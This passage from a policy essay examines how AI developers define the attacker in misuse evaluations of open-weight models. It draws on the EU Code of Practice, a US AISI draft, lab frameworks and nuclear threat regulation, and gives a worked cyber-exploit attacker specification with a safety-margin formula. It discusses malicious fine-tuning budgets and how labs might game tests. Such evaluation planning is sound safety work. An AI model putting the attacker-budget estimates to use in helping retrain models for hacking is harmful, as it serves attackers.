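Signing is optional, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Act itself is binding, and the EU's AI Office began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission can now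 demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

#### The American draft guidelines

The closest American text is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, doesn't appear to have published a final version. Its parent agency, NIST, describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

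The draft is more specific than the Code about testers who have fewer resources than the attacker. It advises evaluators to "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". They can also make the testers' task easier to compensate, for example by dividing a complex task into pieces. The institute suggests a margin of safety to allow for what attackers learn after release, and a larger one where the risk is more severe or less certain.

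An appendix on chemical and biological misuse comes closest to a template. It suggests three non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little of either. A lab would assess each one's scientific expertise, time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models, including by fine-tuning them on private data. The institute also suggests considering researchers who cause harm by accident. The appendix gives no figures for any of this, so two labs could follow it and still test against very different attackers.

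#### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to approximating "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", including by using the best available scaffolds and, if it plans to release the weights, by fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues listed their simple scaffolds among the weaknesses of the gpt-oss tests, so the cybersecurity test arguably fell short of OpenAI's own policy.

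In the same framework, OpenAI writes that it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework dates from April 2025, so this was already OpenAI's general policy four months before the gpt-oss release. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty, but gives no method for deciding how much to add to a score.

The High threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the small-steps problem. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards but must keep them more protective than the other developer's. An open release could hardly meet that condition, because users can remove the safeguards. The framework therefore seems to leave little room for the marginal-risk argument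 that a High model's weights can be published because another developer has already published theirs.

OpenAI wrote this policy for itself, but some of it now has legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's document for this purpose is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it repeats the lower-bound wording and promises "appropriate safety margins". When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A company in this position must follow its framework by law, but it chose the attacker in that framework itself.

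#### Other developers

METR compared the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025, and found that seven covered how to draw out a model's full capabilities. Several describe the people a model would have to help with biological or other unconventional weapons before the developer considered it dangerous:

| Developer | Who the model would have to help |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. At a higher level, moderately resourced state programmes |
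| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill. At higher levels, well-resourced and highly skilled groups |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific education, or experts with PhD-level training |
| G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates | An individual with only introductory experience of biology |

These descriptions cover only the person who uses the model, not the person who alters it. That is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer controls any fine-tuning. A specification for an open-weight model needs to describe both, since a novice can use a model that experts have retrained.

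### A worked specification

The example below covers one danger, finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing working exploits for them. Biology would need different entries, especially for data and attempts. All values are illustrative. Prices use the late-November rate of $2.95 per H100 hour, and the imagined release date is January 2027.

| Field | Small group | Funded organisation |
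|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $25,000 | $10 million |
| Computing | 5,000 H100-hours (about $15,000) | 1 million H100-hours (about $3 million) |
| People who alter the model | Two programmers, one of whom has fine-tuned models before | Ten machine-learning engineers, one of them a former employee of a leading lab |
| People who use it | One competent hacker | Five professional hackers |
| Specialist data | Public competition solutions and vulnerability reports | 20,000 hours of paid expert work, and records of its own past intrusions |
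| Outside help | Any open model, including altered ones, and closed models with their safeguards on | The same, plus contractors who don't know the purpose |
| Attempts | 400 at each of 6 targets | 10,000 at each of 20 targets |
| Length of the effort | 6 months | 18 months |
| Number of such attackers | 1,000 | 5 |
| Time horizon | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Excluded actors | Anyone with more resources, whom the other column covers | Anyone who already has an equally capable hacking model, and anyone with more than $10 million |
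| Safety margin | 10 points | 18.5 points |

The entries have to be consistent with one another. If each attempt takes an hour on one H100, the small group's attempts use 2,400 of its 5,000 hours, leaving the rest for training. At 10,000 attempts per target, they would take 60,000 hours, which is more than the group has. The IAEA warns nuclear regulators against combining the most extreme features of different attackers for much the same reason.

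The former lab employee is the nearest equivalent to the insider in a nuclear design basis threat. Attackers don't need an insider to obtain open weights, but someone who has trained similar models would know which methods work and which waste money.

The number of attackers affects the safety margin. Both the EU Code and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft mention the number of malicious actors as something to consider.

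The funded organisation's column excludes two actors. Leaving out the one that already has an equally capable hacking model doesn't weaken the lab's conclusion much. But the actor with $50 million might gain a great deal from the release, so the lab should state that its result doesn't apply to that actor.

#### Calculating the margin

A margin should cover falling costs, any gap between the computing used in the test and the attacker's, and the luck of the most successful attacker. One simple way to combine them is

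margin = *s* × (*H*/*h* + log₂(*A*/*T*)) + *d*

As before, *s* is the gain per doubling of effort, *H* is the time horizon and *h* is the time it takes for costs to halve. *A* is the compute the attacker uses and *T* is the compute used in the test, so log₂(*A*/*T*) is the number of doublings between them, which is negative if the test uses more compute than the attacker. The last term, *d*, is how far the luckiest attacker is likely to finish above the average one.

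Suppose each doubling adds three points, costs halve every year, and similar attackers' scores have a standard deviation of three points. Under the normal distribution used earlier, the best of 1,000 attackers scores about 10 points above the average, and the best of five scores about 3.5 points above it.

The small group is cheap to imitate. Testing with 40,000 H100-hours, eight times what the group has, costs the lab about $118,000. Those three doublings cancel out three years of falling costs, which leaves a margin of 10 points for luck. For the organisation, if the lab can afford only 250,000 hours, a quarter of the attacker's computing and so two doublings less, the margin is 3 × (3 + 2) + 3.5, or 18.5 points.

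The formula covers only computing. A lab that employs no professional hackers can't make up for that with more H100s, so it would have to hire some or widen the margin further. The formula also relies on the lab's own run being typical, which the lab should check by repeating it. Nor does the formula account for time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, while this organisation has a year and a half.

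#### Two specifications, two decisions

Suppose the lab considers a score of 50% dangerous, and its tests produce these results:

| | Small group | Funded organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 30% | 40% |
| Safety margin | 10 points | 18.5 points |
| Score with margin | 40% | 58.5% |
| Below the 50% line? | Yes | No |

Given the same model and test results, a lab would publish the weights if it had specified only the small group, but withhold them if it had also specified the funded organisation.

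The second lab could pay about $3 million to run the organisation's full million hours. If the score rose by the expected three points per doubling, it would reach 46% and the margin would shrink to 12.5 points, so the total would still be 58.5%. If the score reached only 41%, a gain of half a point per doubling, the margin would fall to 5 points and the total to 46%, low enough to release the model. More testing therefore helps the lab's case only if it shows that returns are levelling off. To be sure of that, the lab would also have to vary its data and scaffold.

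The first lab's test also leaves out any retrained version that an honest company might publish later, because the lab gave the small group only the altered models that existed at the time. A lab that tests only against a small group therefore needs a separate argument that nobody will publish a stronger version before the end of 2029, which is hard to make for a popular model.

### What to borrow from nuclear regulators

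A lab should finish assessing the threat before it discusses what it can afford to test. The NRC combined intelligence analysis with industry comments in 2003 and later separated them. A lab's analysts could submit a description of the attacker they consider realistic before they learn the test budget or the release date. Managers would then decide how much of that description the test should cover.

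If the managers choose a weaker attacker, the lab should publish the descriptions of both attackers. This is much like the NRC commissioner's proposal to keep the larger vehicle bomb but exempt some plants.

The lab should also publish its criteria for leaving out an attacker, and write them before applying them. The NRC never adopted detailed criteria, and its commissioners used different ones. A lab has less reason for secrecy than the NRC does. An attacker who knows how many people a nuclear plant's guards expect to face can bring more. Learning that a lab tested with a million H100-hours gives an attacker a rough idea of how hard the job is, but doesn't help them overcome a defense in the same way. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasonably advises against wide sharing of some sensitive threat information, which would include the details of dangerous training data, but that advice doesn't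 apply to budgets, team sizes or reasons for exclusions.

The specification should also record dissent. Because each commissioner had voted and commented in writing, GAO could reconstruct the argument over the two weapons that the commissioners removed. OpenAI already documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders would find it more useful if a lab also published objections to how the attacker was defined, such as "two of the seven reviewers thought the data budget was too small".

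The specification needs a date for its next review. The IAEA suggests every 12 to 18 months for nuclear threats. Under the Code, developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and earlier if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. They must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for releasing a model. For an attacker specification, those conditions could include:

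- someone publishes a version of the model that beats the lab's own score
- the cost of reaching a given score falls faster than the lab assumed
- a free tool starts doing work that the specification reserved for experts
- someone carries out a serious attack with an open model, using a method the lab left out

Choosing these events in advance makes it harder to explain them away later. If the NRC had written down in 1984 what would change its mind, it might have required vehicle barriers before 1994.

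Finally, the lab should keep testing after the model has passed. The guards who left their positions after counting the expected number of attackers had prepared only for the attackers in their specification. A lab can avoid this mistake by estimating how much effort it would take to make the model dangerous. In the example, the organisation's test score of 40% is ten points below the 50% line. If each doubling of computing adds three points, reaching that line would take about ten times the test's computing, or 2.5 million H100-hours. That would cost about $7.4 million now, and around $900,000 by the end of 2029 if costs halve every year. Readers could compare this price with the budget of any attacker, including one the lab excluded.

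### Where the comparison with nuclear plants fails

A lab has to include its safety margin before it releases a model, because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither would remove those copies. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can add guards when the NRC revises the threat that plants must defend against.

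Revising the specification after a release is still somewhat useful, because the lab can warn software companies that attacks have become cheaper, help them find flaws in their software before attackers do, and hold back its next model.

AI labs also have far fewer real attacks to learn from. Most known misuse of AI models takes little effort, so the NRC's screening factors would rule out almost every attacker who retrains a model to make it more dangerous.

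But a lab, unlike nuclear regulators, can carry out most of the attack for real. A malicious fine-tuning test changes the model's weights, and the lab can repeat it with different budgets and teams. An AI specification should therefore rely more on experiments than on past incidents. Experiments can measure what an attacker could achieve with a given amount of money, but not who would want to spend it.

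The biggest institutional difference is that the NRC defines the attacker for the companies it regulates, while an AI developer usually defines its own. The nuclear industry influenced the NRC's definition, but it had to persuade the regulator first. The AI Office could question a developer's choice by using its power to request information. A government could go further and publish minimum attacker specifications for every lab to use. The American draft already envisages government agencies supplying labs with threat profiles for their evaluations. This would also help with the shortage of evidence, because those agencies may know about attempts that never became public.

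### Would a fixed attacker invite gaming?

A lab that knows exactly which attacker it must test against may prepare only for that attacker. It could make the weights resist just the training method used in the test, or set the attacker's budget just below the amount needed to make the model dangerous. A vaguer specification would make this harder.

A vague specification makes other kinds of gaming easier, though. A lab that has promised to consider "well-resourced" attackers can decide after seeing the scores that this meant a budget of $1 million. If it has to write down $1 million beforehand, outsiders can ask why it didn't choose $5 million, and compare its figure with those of other labs.

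Labs are also meant to do some optimising against the specified attacker. The NRC invented its attacker so that plants would design their defences against it. If a lab removes hacking data from a model's training until the funded organisation can no longer make the model dangerous, that is a real improvement, provided that other attackers with similar means would also fail.

To check this, testers need to use attacks the developer doesn't expect. The NRC hides the details of the attack from the public but gives them to the plants, so the plants aren't surprised. AI testers should instead publish the attacker's resources but keep some of the test questions and fine-tuning methods from the developer. The developer would then know how strong the attack will be but not what form it will take. It could still choose a conveniently weak attacker to begin with, unless someone else set a minimum strength.
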